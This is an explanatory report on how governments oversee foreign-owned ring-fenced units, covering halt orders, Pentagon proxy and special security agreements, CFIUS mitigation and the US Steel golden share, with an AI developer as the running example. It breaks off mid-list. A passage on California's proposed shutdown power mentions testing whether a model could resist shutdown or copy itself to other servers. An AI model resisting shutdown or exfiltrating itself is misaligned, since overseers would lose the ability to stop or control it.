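# Ring-fenced local units under one government's control: proxy boards, Project Texas and who could order an AI unit to halt

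## What a ring-fenced unit is, and what it means for a halt order to bind it

A company that works in two countries answers to two governments, and one may tell it to stop work that the other wants it to continue. The risk of such a conflict is greatest in fields that states treat as matters of national security, such as defence, telecommunications and now artificial intelligence. In these fields, a government will sometimes let a foreign-owned business operate on its soil only if the company separates the local part from its owner and accepts official oversight of that part, which is then called a ring-fenced unit. The best-known case is Project Texas, TikTok's plan for separating its American business from its Chinese parent, ByteDance. The United States also requires ring-fences of foreign-owned firms that do classified work, and the United Kingdom can attach similar conditions to a takeover.

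Clashes of this kind are much older than the AI industry. In 1965 a French appeal court heard a case about a French trailer maker whose majority shareholders were American. A French customer had ordered a large batch of trailers for export to China, and the US authorities began to investigate the deal, according to the case brief in Quimbee's *Fruehauf Corp. v. Massardy*. In 1976 the members of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) adopted a common text on the problem. Under the OECD's *Conflicting requirements imposed on multinational enterprises*, each member should show "moderation and restraint" before it makes a rule that conflicts with another member's law, and should consult the other on request. A June 1991 decision also allows any member to take such a conflict to an OECD committee. The text does not rank one government's order above another's, so it does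 not settle which order a company should follow if the two governments will not compromise. China is not a member, so the OECD procedure does not cover a dispute between Washington and Beijing.

### Parent, unit and the two states

The parent is the company that owns all or part of the unit. The home state is where the parent has its seat. The host state is where the unit operates, and it oversees the unit.

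Law, governance or technology can separate the unit from its parent, and many arrangements combine them. The unit may be a separate company with its own contracts and duties to local regulators. Its board may include people the host state has approved, with the parent's executives barred from instructing its staff. It may have its own servers and passwords, so that the parent's engineers cannot log in.

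The parent keeps an ownership stake throughout, unlike in a full sale. Once a buyer from the host state owns the whole business, the old parent has no shares through which its home government could apply pressure. Nationalisation also removes the parent, but it makes the host state the owner, with the power to appoint and dismiss managers. Local data storage does far less than either, because it leaves control with the parent. A firm can keep every customer record on servers in the host country while engineers at headquarters open those records and the head office decides what the software does with them.

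The running example is an AI developer with its parent company in state A and a unit in state B. B let the unit open on condition that B oversee it, and the parent signed an agreement accepting this. The unit has its own data centre in B and a copy of the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computers can run the model. The parent keeps another copy in A. If the unit instead had to call a data centre in A for every answer, it would depend on the parent's machines whatever the terms of the agreement.

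### What counts as a halt order

A halt order is a government's legally binding instruction to stop an activity, such as training or running an AI model. A pause that a company chooses for itself is not a halt order. For example, Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* reported that Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, put a delay of at least six weeks on training its next model. The opposite of a halt order is an order to continue, which is a government's binding instruction not to stop an activity or close a site.

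Anthropic has also received something close to a halt order from its home government. At 5:21 pm on 12 June 2026, the US government sent it an export control directive, which Anthropic describes in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The directive barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using the models Fable 5 and Mythos 5, whether they were inside or outside the United States.

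The directive did not order a general shutdown, as CADE Project notes in *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order*. Anthropic still switched both models off for everyone because it could not reliably check users' nationalities in real time, according to Financial Express' *US lifts curbs on Anthropic’s powerful AI models*. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, and the company said it would start restoring access the next day, as Engadget reported in *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026).

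In the running example, that directive's ban by nationality would cover most of the staff of a unit in B, since citizens of B are foreigners to A. But even if the parent complied fully in A, the unit's data centre would still have the weights and could still run the model. The directive also left the models intact, so Anthropic could bring them back within a day of getting permission. A unit with its own copy could do the same without waiting for permission if its managers chose to.

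American politicians want wider powers than export control gives them. The AI Kill Switch Act, a House bill of July 2026, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). In September, Florida's attorney general requested an emergency order to stop OpenAI from developing models, as Bonifacic reported in *Florida AG requests emergency order to stop OpenAI model development* (2026). In November, California's government published recommendations that include a state power to order an immediate shutdown, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). In late November 2026 the House bill was still in committee, and the California proposal was a draft that the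 governor wanted lawmakers to pass within 30 days, but the clauses in these two texts already address separate obstacles to making a stop order effective.

### Four senses of "bind"

To say that an order binds a company can mean that the state has legal authority over it ("authority"), that the state can punish disobedience because people or assets are within its reach ("reach"), that the people in charge would obey ("obedience"), or that obeying would actually stop the work ("effect"). These four usually go together for an ordinary domestic firm, so nobody needs to separate them, but a ring-fence can divide them among different parties.

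**Authority** means being legally entitled to give the order. A state normally has it over activity on its territory and over companies formed under its law, and it can gain more by contract, as B does when the parent signs the oversight agreement. A company's location alone is not enough. California is home to some of the largest AI developers, yet it currently has no power to order the immediate shutdowns it proposes, as UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* notes. Under the proposal, a developer would have to obey an order at once and throughout court review, unless the court granted a temporary injunction.

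A statute's definitions can also leave gaps. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the federal bill covers only systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train and that an operator offers to others. The operator must also have earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year. The bill would not cover a unit that trained a powerful model and kept it in-house.

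B can have the authority to order a halt but no power to bring one about. Suppose the unit's managers leave B, take the company's money with them, and run the model on rented machines in a third country. The agreement still entitles B to order a halt, but B has nobody to fine and the managers ignore the order. Even if they complied, a partner firm with its own copy of the weights would keep running the model.

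**Reach** depends on whom the state can compel or what it can seize, and the person it can compel may not be the one whose work must stop. In a 1999 fraud case, a New York court froze a defendant's assets worldwide and appointed a fiscal agent. The court had power over the defendant, who owned foreign companies, so the agent was to take control of them by having the defendant himself make the appointment, according to the website Conflict of Laws.

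Two states can use their reach against the same corporate group, and their demands can conflict. In 2009 an American bankruptcy court ordered a claimant to produce documents from its French affiliate, even though the claimant objected that the affiliate could be prosecuted under French law for complying, according to Mondaq (2009). A parent company with money in state A and a unit in state B could face the same conflict.

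Some companies could afford the fines for defying a halt order. The AI Kill Switch Act would set penalties of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. At the maximum rate, 25 days of defiance would use up a year's earnings from a system that earns $500 million a year, the bill's threshold. An operator that earned $10 billion a year from its system could pay the maximum every day for a year, about $7.3 billion, and have about $2.7 billion left before costs.

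In this example, A has reach but does not meet the other conditions. A's law on AI applies only to work done in A, so A has no authority over the unit. A can still cancel the parent's government contracts, and it does so after the unit ignores its demand to stop. The unit's managers, whom B approved, keep working and let the parent take the loss. Even if they had complied, B could have restarted the model from a backup at a local cloud firm.

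**Obedience** depends on the people in control. Anthropic thought the June directive was a mistake but announced the same day that it was complying, as one would expect of a company whose management and head office are in the country that gave the order. Drafters of the new powers are preparing for less cooperative firms. California's shutdown power would apply when companies refuse to contain a system that goes wrong, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. The version that Saxena describes in *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days* covers a developer that "cannot or will not" contain the danger. Only a developer that will not act is disobedient, since one that cannot act may be willing to.

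People may also obey a government that cannot compel them. If the unit's engineers are citizens of A who live in B, A's ministry might ask them to stop work. A's laws don't cover their work abroad, and they have no property in A for it to seize, but they might still stop out of loyalty to their country. B could then bring in replacements the next morning and resume training from the last saved copy.

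**Effect** depends partly on engineering. Al Bayan's *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات*, an Arabic newspaper report on the California plan, says developers would have to work with their cloud providers to prepare ways to stop training, disable autonomous agents and restrict access. Independent specialists would test these procedures regularly, partly to check that a model could not resist shutdown or copy its components to other servers. The California report acknowledges that models already running on independent outside servers are hard to disable. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*, a blog for risk managers, calls a shutdown order that nobody can carry out "a paper control". The blog is a weak source, but its point is sound and applies directly to a company with weights in two countries, where the parent's copy in A still works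 if B halts the unit.

An order can have this last quality without the other three. Suppose the unit has trained a new model by itself and holds the only copy, and a third state with no connection to the company demands that it stop. If the unit complied, the work would end everywhere. But the third state has no law that covers the unit and no company assets it could seize, and the managers ignore the demand.

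### The two conflicts and the two questions

In the running example, the governments can disagree about a halt in two ways. B may order a halt while A wants the work to continue, perhaps because B thinks the model is dangerous and A counts on the income or the strategic advantage. Or A may order a halt while B wants the work to continue, for instance because B's hospitals and ministries have come to rely on the unit's model.

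B can enforce its own halt order physically, because the machines are on its soil and its police can go to the site. A can tell the parent to keep the unit running, but the parent would need staff in B who were willing to defy the government of the country they live in. A halt order from A would naturally go to the parent, which can stop its own work, withhold money and send no further versions of the model. Whether the parent can also stop the unit depends on how much control the ring-fence left it, so the better the separation works, the less A's order achieves in B.

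Stopping a training run also requires less than continuing it. One party with access to the power supply or the passwords can end the run. Keeping it going takes electricity, working chips, staff and the weights at the same time, so whoever orders it to continue has to secure all four.

Every legal form of ring-fencing therefore raises two questions: who can order the unit to stop, and who can forbid it to stop? These can be different parties. If governments A and B can each order a stop and neither can forbid one, the unit runs only while both are content, and the more cautious government gets its way. If B can also forbid stopping, a halt order from A meets a contrary command, and the outcome depends on reach, obedience and effect. The power to forbid stopping can also take forms other than an order to continue, such as a government's contractual veto over closing a site or, possibly, a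 requirement that the unit get its parent company's consent before shutting down.

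## Proxy agreements and special security agreements: who commands a foreign-owned defence contractor

Both questions have fairly detailed answers in the American defence industry, because the US government publishes the template contracts that foreign parents sign. The government's bargaining power comes from the facility clearance, a licence that a company needs to do classified work. A company under foreign control cannot get one until the government is satisfied that the foreign owner can neither see the secrets nor disrupt the work.

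eCFR's *National Industrial Security Program Operating Manual (NISPOM)* (2020), the rulebook for cleared contractors, sets the legal test. A US company is under foreign ownership, control or influence (FOCI) when a foreign interest has the power to decide matters in a way that could expose classified information or harm the performance of a classified contract. Under the Department of Defense's *National Industrial Security Program* (2014), a manual for the Pentagon's own officials, the test is met even if the foreign interest has never used that power. Two parent companies with identical shareholdings can get different terms because officials also consider where the owner comes from, including any record of spying on the United States, any stake held by a foreign government, and the security agreements between the two countries.

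The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), called the Defense Security Service until 2019, applies these rules for the Pentagon. A company seeking its first clearance cannot get one until safeguards are in place. A company that already has a clearance can keep it while it negotiates them in good faith, provided there is no sign that secrets are at risk. If it will not agree to safeguards, DCSA invalidates the clearance, and the company cannot receive new classified material or bid for new classified contracts. If no safeguard would be enough, DCSA revokes the clearance.

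A cleared company must also notify DCSA when it starts negotiating a sale to a foreign buyer, and attach a plan for dealing with the buyer's influence. CFIUS, the committee that reviews foreign investments for security risk, examines the same purchase in parallel under its own rules.

These terms apply only if the company wants classified work. A parent that dislikes them can refuse and have its American company sell unclassified goods instead. DCSA can also grant a limited clearance for a single contract, without any of the usual agreements, if a government customer says that access to classified information is essential to that contract.

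### From a board resolution to a voting trust

DCSA has five standard instruments for dealing with foreign ownership. The more power the owner's shares carry, the more the owner has to give up.

| Instrument | Owner's position | What the owner keeps | What the owner gives up |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Board resolution | Too few votes to elect a director | Shares and votes | Access to classified information, and any post with influence over classified work |
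| Security control agreement | A right to board representation, but no control | Shares, votes and representation on the board | Access to classified information, and a board free of government-approved outsiders |
| Special security agreement (SSA) | Effective ownership or control | Shares, votes, board seats and a voice in business decisions | A majority on the board, and unauthorised access to classified information |
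| Proxy agreement | Effective ownership or control | Legal title, dividends and a say in a few major decisions | Voting rights and board seats |
| Voting trust | Effective ownership or control | The financial benefit of the shares and a say in the same major decisions | Voting rights, board seats and legal title |

DCSA's *Mitigation Agreements* illustrates a board resolution with a British citizen who holds 10% of the voting stock and has no right to a board seat. The company's board identifies the shareholder, certifies that he will have no access to secrets, and confirms each year that the arrangement still works. A Danish corporation with 25% and a right to board representation would need a security control agreement, which adds at least one outside director, who must be a US citizen with a clearance and no ties to the owner. These percentages are only examples, and DCSA can reject an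 instrument that seems to fit the shareholding.

A majority owner usually has to choose between an SSA, which can limit the company's access to classified material, and a proxy agreement, which takes away most of the owner's control. The Pentagon's manual classes an SSA as "mitigation" of foreign control and a proxy agreement or voting trust as "negation" of it. A company under an SSA may need a national interest determination before it can see the most sensitive material, such as top secret files, intelligence from protected sources or nuclear weapons data. If another agency controls the material, that agency must agree too. A company under a proxy agreement can compete for the same work without a determination.

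The difference is even larger when a foreign government controls the parent. The Pentagon must then issue a waiver before it can give the American company a contract involving this most sensitive material, unless the company is under a proxy agreement or voting trust.

### Outside directors under a special security agreement

DCSA's standard SSA board has three outside directors, one or two of the company's officers, and one or two inside directors who represent the parent. The outside directors must be US citizens living in the United States, with clearances and no previous involvement with the company, its affiliates or its parent. The officers are also cleared US citizens, but the inside directors have no clearance.

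The Pentagon requires more outside directors than inside directors. DCSA decides case by case, according to the security risk, whether the outside directors must also be a majority of the whole board. They have three of the five votes on the smallest standard board. On the largest, they have three of seven, so the parent's two directors could win an ordinary business vote if both officers joined them.

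Outside directors have a duty to put US national security first and the interests of the company and its shareholders second, according to Brower and Capito (2025), in *Navigating Foreign Ownership Mitigation in the Commercial Space Era*. The two lawyers, who advise companies on national security reviews, write that a parent under an SSA cannot direct the company to take or avoid most actions. The parent also cannot easily replace a director it considers incompetent, because it usually has to notify the government first, and the director can then complain that the parent is trying to take improper control. Even if the complaint is baseless, the parent has to defend itself to the agency that the company's clearance depends on.

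### Proxy holders

Under a proxy agreement, the parent has no representatives on the board. The official template, DCSA's *Proxy Agreement*, is a contract between the parent companies, the US company, at least three proxy holders and the Department of Defense. The parent nominates the first proxy holders, but they cannot take office until DCSA approves them. They must meet much the same citizenship, residence and independence requirements as outside directors.

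The parent has much less say over their successors. When a seat becomes vacant, the remaining proxy holders choose a nominee, and the parent may not suggest a name. It has 20 days to veto the nominee and need not give a reason. But after three vetoes in a row, the third nominee takes the seat with DCSA's approval unless the parent appeals to DCSA with reasonable cause.

Removing a proxy holder is harder. The parent can do so on its own authority only for gross negligence or wilful misconduct, after giving DCSA 20 days' notice. It can also ask for a dismissal if a proxy holder breaks the agreement, for instance by failing to protect the parent's legitimate economic interests, but DCSA alone decides whether to grant the request.

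The proxy holders vote the parent's shares as if they owned them, and they can appoint or dismiss the other directors. They must act in the US national interest first, and in the interests of the company and its shareholders where these are compatible with it. They may not take direction from the parent outside the agreement's exceptions, and must immediately notify DCSA of any improper attempt to influence them. The company pays them, and the company and the parent must cover legal claims against them unless they have been grossly negligent or committed wilful misconduct.

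The parent keeps mostly financial rights. It receives dividends, financial data and a version of the annual audit with restricted information removed. It can also sell its shares, as long as it tells DCSA before signing a sale agreement. The US company must be able to survive as a business without the parent, which makes it harder for the parent to control the company by withholding money.

A voting trust works in almost the same way, except that the trustees also take legal title to the shares.

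### The security committee and the walls around the company

Every company under a security control agreement, SSA, proxy agreement or voting trust must have a Government Security Committee, a permanent committee of its board. Its members are company directors, not government officials. In an SSA company, they are the outside directors and the cleared officers on the board, so the parent's inside directors have no seat. In a proxy company, they are the proxy holders and the cleared officers on the board.

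The committee must ensure that the company protects classified information, investigates violations and reports them. Under the Pentagon's manual, it must also keep the company from acting in ways that would harm its classified contracts. The committee's main adviser is the facility security officer. Management selects this officer but needs the agreement of the committee's chair to appoint or replace them. A technology control officer advises the committee on export-controlled information.

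Several written plans put the separation into practice. The technology control plan sets out badges, escorts, separate work areas and other measures that keep foreign staff and visitors away from information they are not allowed to see. The electronic communications plan maps the company's networks and shows which ones the parent may share. It covers firewalls, remote administration and separate email servers, and under the proxy template it must also prevent the parent from using phone calls, video meetings or messages to influence the company improperly. A location plan keeps the company's staff and buildings apart from the parent's.

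An affiliated operations plan governs what the companies may do for each other. Under the proxy template, they cannot share employees without DCSA's approval. The security committee can approve ordinary commercial contracts with the parent by majority vote. The US company may use the parent's technology in classified work if it notifies the government customers concerned. A company whose board is fully insulated can therefore still depend on the parent as a supplier.

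Meetings between the company and the parent's group are controlled wherever they take place. In a proxy company, a designated proxy holder must approve each business visit in advance, and staff must report social meetings afterwards. Visits of more than 30 consecutive business days, or more than 200 days in a year, also need DCSA's approval. The proxy holders meet the parent once a year, or more often if they all agree. They can also call a meeting at any time about the few decisions on which the parent still has a say. DCSA approves the agenda beforehand, and nothing the parent suggests at the meeting binds the company. An SSA allows more routine contact, and the security committee decides how much notice visitors must give.

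DCSA meets the security committee once a year to review how the agreement is working. The company also files an annual compliance report, which includes any violations and changes in management. A proxy company's report must also list foreign creditors, significant sources of foreign income, and transfers of classified or export-controlled information to the parent's group.

These restrictions need not cover everything a parent owns in the United States. Brower and Capito suggest that foreign investors consider putting classified work in a lower-level subsidiary that can support itself, so that the agreement does not cover the commercial business above it. The parent can then run the rest of its American operations normally.

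### Decisions the parent keeps

Under the proxy template, the proxy holders need the parent's written approval before they can:

- sell or dispose of the company's capital assets or business;
- pledge or mortgage its assets, except to raise working capital or pay for capital improvements;
- merge, consolidate or reorganise the company;
- dissolve it; or
- file for bankruptcy.

Any of these steps is void if the proxy holders take it without the parent's approval. The regulation permits but does not require such limits, and it describes them only as approvals that the parent can withhold. Under the template, the proxy holders also agree that if the parent requests one of these steps in writing, they will do what is necessary to recommend, authorise or approve it, in keeping with US law. The parent can therefore start the process of dissolving the company as well as block it.

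SSA parents have a comparable list. Brower and Capito quote the SSA template as allowing the parent to "prevent" a merger, reorganisation or dissolution, a sale or pledge of substantially all the assets, or a voluntary bankruptcy filing. This wording lets the parent veto closing the whole company, but does not let it shut down a particular project. An SSA parent keeps its voting shares, however, so it may be able to push for dissolution as a shareholder, while the outside directors monitor what it does.

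### Can the parent stop a project?

Suppose a proxy company is writing radar software for the US Air Force, and its parent, under pressure from its home government, wants the work to end. The parent cannot instruct the programmers or the chief executive. If it tells the proxy holders to cancel the project, they must reject the instruction and report it to DCSA.

The parent could ask them to dissolve the company, but this would end every other project too and might destroy most of the value of its investment. It could instead demand a sale, but the buyer might carry on with the software. A request for dissolution might also run into difficulty, because the Department of Defense has the final say on what the agreement means and would have an interest in reading the parent's right narrowly.

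More selectively, the parent could stop supplying something the project needs. If the radar software relied on code that the parent updated every month, ending the updates could slow or halt the work without any vote. The proxy agreement makes such dependence visible to the government customer but does not rule it out. Whether the parent could lawfully stop deliveries would depend on its supply contract with the company.

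Parents have more influence under an SSA. Their inside directors can argue for ending a project, and on the larger boards those directors can win an ordinary vote if the officers support them. Brower and Capito advise parents to remind outside directors that closing a production line or cutting jobs may be good for shareholders without harming national security. That argument could work for a product that is losing money, but it would be much weaker if a foreign government had ordered the closure, particularly if the line served a classified American contract.

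BAE Systems, Inc., the American subsidiary of Britain's BAE Systems plc, has long operated under an SSA. The British government also holds a special share in the parent, which protects long-standing rules that limit foreign shareholdings and require a majority of the parent's board to be British citizens. The rules help to keep BAE British but do not give ministers the right to manage its factories.

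If the British government wanted BAE Systems, Inc. to stop building a vehicle for the US Army, it would first have to persuade or legally compel the company's British parent. The parent could then make the case through its inside directors, but under the standard terms, outside directors whose first duty is to US national security would outnumber them. If the contract were classified, the security committee would also have to consider how stopping would harm the contract's performance, and the inside directors would have no vote on that committee. DCSA adapts its agreements to each company, so BAE's terms may differ from the standard ones. Even so, a British halt order would be unlikely to succeed unless the Americans on the board agreed with it.

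### Can the US government stop it, or forbid it to stop?

The government can stop classified work by taking away the company's access to secrets. If a company or its parent seriously breaks the proxy agreement, the template lists further remedies:

- transferring the company's classified contracts to another qualified firm, at the company's expense;
- ending its classified contracts and refusing it new ones;
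- revoking its facility clearance; and
- suspending or barring it from all US government contracts.

None of these is itself an order to stop an activity. A company that lost its clearance could continue unclassified research with its own money and sell the results to private customers. Someone who broke a criminal law, for example by disclosing secrets, could face criminal penalties, but under the proxy agreement it would not be a crime to ignore an official who wanted a lawful commercial project to end.

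The sanction's force depends on how much of a company's revenue comes from classified contracts. A company with sales of $1 billion a year, $900 million of it from classified contracts, would lose 90% of its revenue along with its clearance and would probably do almost anything to avoid that. An AI developer with the same total sales but only $20 million in classified work would lose 2%, and might accept the loss to keep a profitable model running. A ban from other federal contracts would increase the developer's loss, but only if it sold much else to the government.

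These instruments broadly take command away from the parent without giving the state a general power of command. The government can still do more than withhold business. DCSA can impose extra safeguards to keep secrets from the parent and, under the regulation, restrictions to protect the performance of classified contracts. If a computer network were leaking secrets to the parent, DCSA could demand that the company disconnect it, even if that stopped a project for weeks. It would be much harder to justify shutting down an unclassified AI model because of what the model itself might do, since the safeguard power exists to protect secrets and the performance of classified contracts.

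The government also has influence through the people it approves. Outside directors and proxy holders must put the US national interest first, and DSS, as DCSA was then called, described most of them as committed to "doing what is best for the country". If the Pentagon asked them to halt a dangerous project, many would probably agree. In terms of the four senses of "bind", the government could get obedience without authority to give the order. But the proxy holders would still have to exercise their own judgement, and could decide that the Pentagon was wrong about the national interest.

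The agreements are even less useful to the government if it wants to order work to continue. They don't oblige a company to keep a project going, although the customer contract may. The government can move classified work to another firm after a serious breach, but the new firm still needs the right staff, equipment and technical data. To compel production, the government would have to use other law, such as the Defense Production Act, under which the president can make companies put defence orders ahead of other business.

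The government controls whether the parent gets its votes back, because only DCSA can terminate a proxy agreement. The parent and the company can jointly ask it to do so at any time, and the Department of Defense may refuse only if national security requires the agreement to continue. After five years, the agreement continues in 30-day periods until the parties replace it or DCSA ends it. A parent whose home government tells it to halt the work therefore cannot cancel the proxy on its own.

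### The 2026 proposal for unclassified contracts

The Pentagon now wants to apply similar rules to companies that handle no secrets. On 7 May 2026 it proposed a rule on foreign ownership for contractors and subcontractors with contracts worth more than $5 million, according to Debevoise's *DoD Proposes New DFARS Rule Expanding Beneficial Ownership and FOCI Reviews* (2026). Disclosure and mitigation duties have generally applied only to companies with facility clearances, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026). Another firm, Pillsbury, cites an estimate that the change would affect more than 37,000 entities, a nearly 20-fold expansion.

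A proposed change to the Pentagon's purchasing rules would require companies to disclose their ultimate owners and foreign ties before receiving a contract, carry out any mitigation the Pentagon required, and keep the information current while the contract lasted. Cooley's *DoD Targets Foreign Ownership Disclosure in Proposed DFARS Rule* (2026) gives 6 July 2026 as the deadline for public comments. The proposal builds on laws passed for the 2020 and 2021 fiscal years and on an internal Pentagon instruction of May 2024, which Latham & Watkins describe as the policy framework for reviews of foreign ownership. While this change was proposed, the five instruments for classified work were still in the contractor rulebook in mid-July 2026.

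A foreign-owned AI developer with no clearance could come under the new rule if it built a custom system for the Pentagon under an $8 million contract. Selling the Pentagon a standard commercial product would usually fall outside the rule, unless officials specifically decided to include the sale. A covered developer might have to accept limits on its parent's influence to keep the contract, but it could instead give up the contract and keep running its models for everyone else.

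## CFIUS mitigation agreements and the US Steel golden share

Staying out of classified work lets a foreign buyer avoid proxy holders and security committees, but not review by the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS). CFIUS can review the purchase of a steelmaker or an AI laboratory that has never held classified information. If it has concerns about a purchase, the usual remedy is a mitigation agreement, a contract in which the companies accept security conditions in return for approval. One such agreement, signed in 2025, gave the president a say over whether US Steel may close its plants.

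### Which deals section 721 covers

CFIUS is a group of federal departments chaired by the Treasury. Its powers come from section 721 of the Defense Production Act of 1950. Most of that act lapses unless Congress renews it, but section 721 is permanent, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Defense Production Act of 1950*.

The section applies to "covered transactions", which are mainly:

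- deals that give a foreign person control of a US business;
- smaller foreign investments in a US business that deals in critical technology, critical infrastructure or Americans' sensitive personal data, if the investor also gets a board or observer seat, access to unpublished technical information, or a say in important decisions about those things;
- some purchases and leases of land near military bases, ports and other sensitive sites.

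The regulations define critical technologies largely by reference to US export control lists, so an AI laboratory could qualify because it develops a controlled technology. It could also qualify because of the information users type into its chatbot.

Apart from the land cases, CFIUS can review a foreign investment only if it is in an existing US business. When a foreign company hires engineers and builds an American laboratory from scratch, CFIUS generally has no deal to review. The unit in the running example started this way, so if state B were the United States, it would need some other law to make its oversight a condition of the unit's opening.

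Most filings are voluntary. A full notice starts a 45-day review, which CFIUS can follow with an investigation of up to 45 more days. If the parties don't file, CFIUS can open a review itself, even after the deal has closed. This power never expires, as HSF Kramer's *Observations on the 2025 CFIUS Annual Report* (2026) notes. In its annual report to Congress for 2025, CFIUS describes a "safe harbor" for cleared deals, which it and the president will not review again except in specific circumstances, such as a material misstatement by the parties or a material violation of a mitigation agreement.

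### The risk has to come from the deal

CFIUS may only mitigate a national security risk that "arises as a result of" the transaction. Suppose a foreign company buys an American laboratory whose model is good at breaking into banks' computer systems. The new owner might give a copy of the model to its home government's hackers, and that risk comes from the sale. Criminals might also misuse the model through the laboratory's public website, but they could do that just as well under American ownership, so on a plain reading of the statute CFIUS may not mitigate that risk.

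Section 721 is also a fallback. CFIUS clears a transaction if other laws adequately address the risk. The president can block one only after finding that other laws, apart from the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, do not give him adequate authority.

A court would probably not hold the government to these limits very firmly, to judge from *White House Secures Corporate Governance Interest in the United States Steel Corporation*, an article in the *Harvard Law Review*. The statute bars courts from reviewing the president's findings about a threat. Courts can review the terms of a mitigation agreement, but they would measure those terms against a security concern that the executive branch had itself defined. In *Ralls Corp. v. CFIUS* (2014), however, the only binding decision on the section's limits, an appeal court required the government to tell an affected company about the action,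 show it the unclassified evidence and let it reply.

An administration could therefore argue that a risk arose from a deal even if the connection was loose, though it would still need a deal. It might argue, for instance, that foreign money was paying for a training run that the laboratory could not otherwise afford.

### Agreements, imposed conditions and presidential orders

A mitigation agreement is a contract that the companies can refuse to sign, but CFIUS can also impose conditions without their consent. In 2025 it imposed interim measures in two cases while still reviewing them. If no conditions would remove the risk, CFIUS can refer the deal to the president, who has 15 days to decide and must announce the decision publicly. He can suspend or prohibit the deal or, if it has already closed, order the buyer to sell.

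Few deals get that far. The parties to seven notices filed in 2025 abandoned their deals because CFIUS could find no adequate conditions or because they would not accept the ones it proposed. Two notices ended in a presidential prohibition.

Even the presidential order, the strongest of these measures, is aimed at ownership. If the president ordered a foreign parent to sell an American AI laboratory, the buyer would get the staff, the data centre and the weights. The order would not stop the laboratory's work, so training could continue throughout the sale.

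### What the agreements usually contain

Mitigation agreements are confidential, but CFIUS's annual report gives examples of terms it adopted in 2025. Many concern who oversees, works at or visits a company. The company may have to appoint a government-approved security officer, director or board observer, bar certain categories of staff from certain posts, and get permission before foreign visitors arrive. CFIUS can also require a proxy agreement or voting trust like those the Pentagon uses for classified contractors.

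The agreement may also require the company to separate its computer networks from the new owner's, keep specified facilities and operations in the United States, and buy some products only from authorised vendors. Before the company moves its stored data, it may have to notify the government and wait for confirmation that there is no objection. The agreement can forbid the company to share trade secrets or technical information with the owner. Independent auditors and monitors check compliance, and officials can inspect the site.

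With terms like these, CFIUS could confine a foreign-owned laboratory's weights to an American data centre and lock out the parent's engineers. Everything the US government might want to seize would then be on its soil, but it would not yet have authority to order a halt. None of CFIUS's examples would let the government make the business stop its ordinary work, although an unpublished agreement could.

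Some CFIUS mitigation agreements come closer to an order to continue operating. They require companies to assure the US government of supply for a defined period, consult it before making certain business decisions, or let it keep certain rights if they leave a line of business. A laboratory that sold a model to the Pentagon might have to promise three more years of service. It couldn't shut down completely during that time, but it could still cut off every other customer and stop training new models.

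### What happens when a company breaks its agreement

The Treasury and at least one other agency monitor each recent agreement. Their officials made 40 site visits in 2025. In 2024, they made 79, and CFIUS imposed five civil penalties, according to Wiley Rein's *CFIUS 2024 Annual Report*. A government shutdown may explain part of the drop in visits, since it disrupted the Committee's work for about a month and a half (Clifford Chance, 2026).

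When monitors find a breach, they first work with the company to fix it, and CFIUS acknowledges that many breaches never lead to a penalty. For a serious breach, CFIUS can impose a fine or reopen its review of the deal. A reopened review can end with the president ordering a sale, which is a much bigger threat than a fine to an owner with billions of dollars in the business.

These remedies apply only when a company breaks its agreement. If the agreement has no term on halting, a laboratory that ignores an official's request to halt has not broken it, so CFIUS can neither fine the laboratory nor reopen the review.

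### Mitigation since the February 2025 policy

CFIUS attaches conditions to a small minority of deals. It adopted mitigation measures or conditions for 25 of the notices filed in 2025, about 12%. That figure includes temporary measures and conditions on deals that the parties later abandoned. Only 15 notices, about 7%, ended in clearance with a mitigation agreement.

In February 2025 the Trump administration published its America First Investment Policy, which aims, among other things, to end open-ended mitigation agreements for investments from countries that the United States treats as foreign adversaries. The share of notices cleared with mitigation fell from about 14% in 2022 and 15% in 2023 to 8% in 2024 and 7% in 2025. Dechert's *CFIUS Annual Report 2026* (2026) observes that most of this fall came before the policy, and the number of notices with some kind of condition was 25 in both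 2024 and 2025. Pillsbury considers the lower numbers consistent with the policy but attributes them partly to the lapses in government funding. A&O Shearman expects that the share of cases with conditions may rise again in 2026.

Older agreements also remain in force under the policy. CFIUS ended 23 agreements and sets of conditions during 2025 and was still monitoring 234 at the end of the year. Four months after announcing the policy, the government also negotiated the most intrusive agreement in recent memory. This was consistent with the policy's wording because the buyer came from Japan, an ally.

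### How the US government got a veto over US Steel

Nippon Steel, Japan's largest steelmaker, announced in December 2023 that it would buy US Steel for about $14 billion. The United Steelworkers union opposed the sale, and so did Joe Biden, Kamala Harris and Donald Trump during the 2024 election campaign. CFIUS agreed that the purchase posed a security risk but could not agree on a remedy, so it referred the decision to President Biden, who prohibited the deal on 3 January 2025.

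Trump ordered a new review in April and changed the prohibition on 13 June. His order, *Regarding the Proposed Acquisition of United States Steel Corporation by Nippon Steel*, keeps the ban in place unless the companies sign a national security agreement by the closing date and "remain in compliance thereafter". If Nippon broke the agreement after closing, the ban would apply again, and Nippon could lose a company it had paid about $14 billion for.

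The deal closed on 18 June. The security agreement remains unpublished, as Fortune (2025) reported, but the companies announced its main terms. *Nippon Steel and U.S. Steel Announce Finalized Merger Agreement* (Friedman, McAllister and colleagues, 2025) describes those terms, based on the announcement. US Steel also had to write the government's rights into its certificate of incorporation, which is public.

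Those rights attach to a single preferred share, the golden share. It pays the government nothing. It does let the government appoint one director, and US Steel needs written consent before it can:

- close, idle or sell its plants, within time limits;
- reduce or delay the investment that Nippon promised;
- move jobs or production abroad;
- change its name or move its headquarters;
- buy certain competing businesses; or
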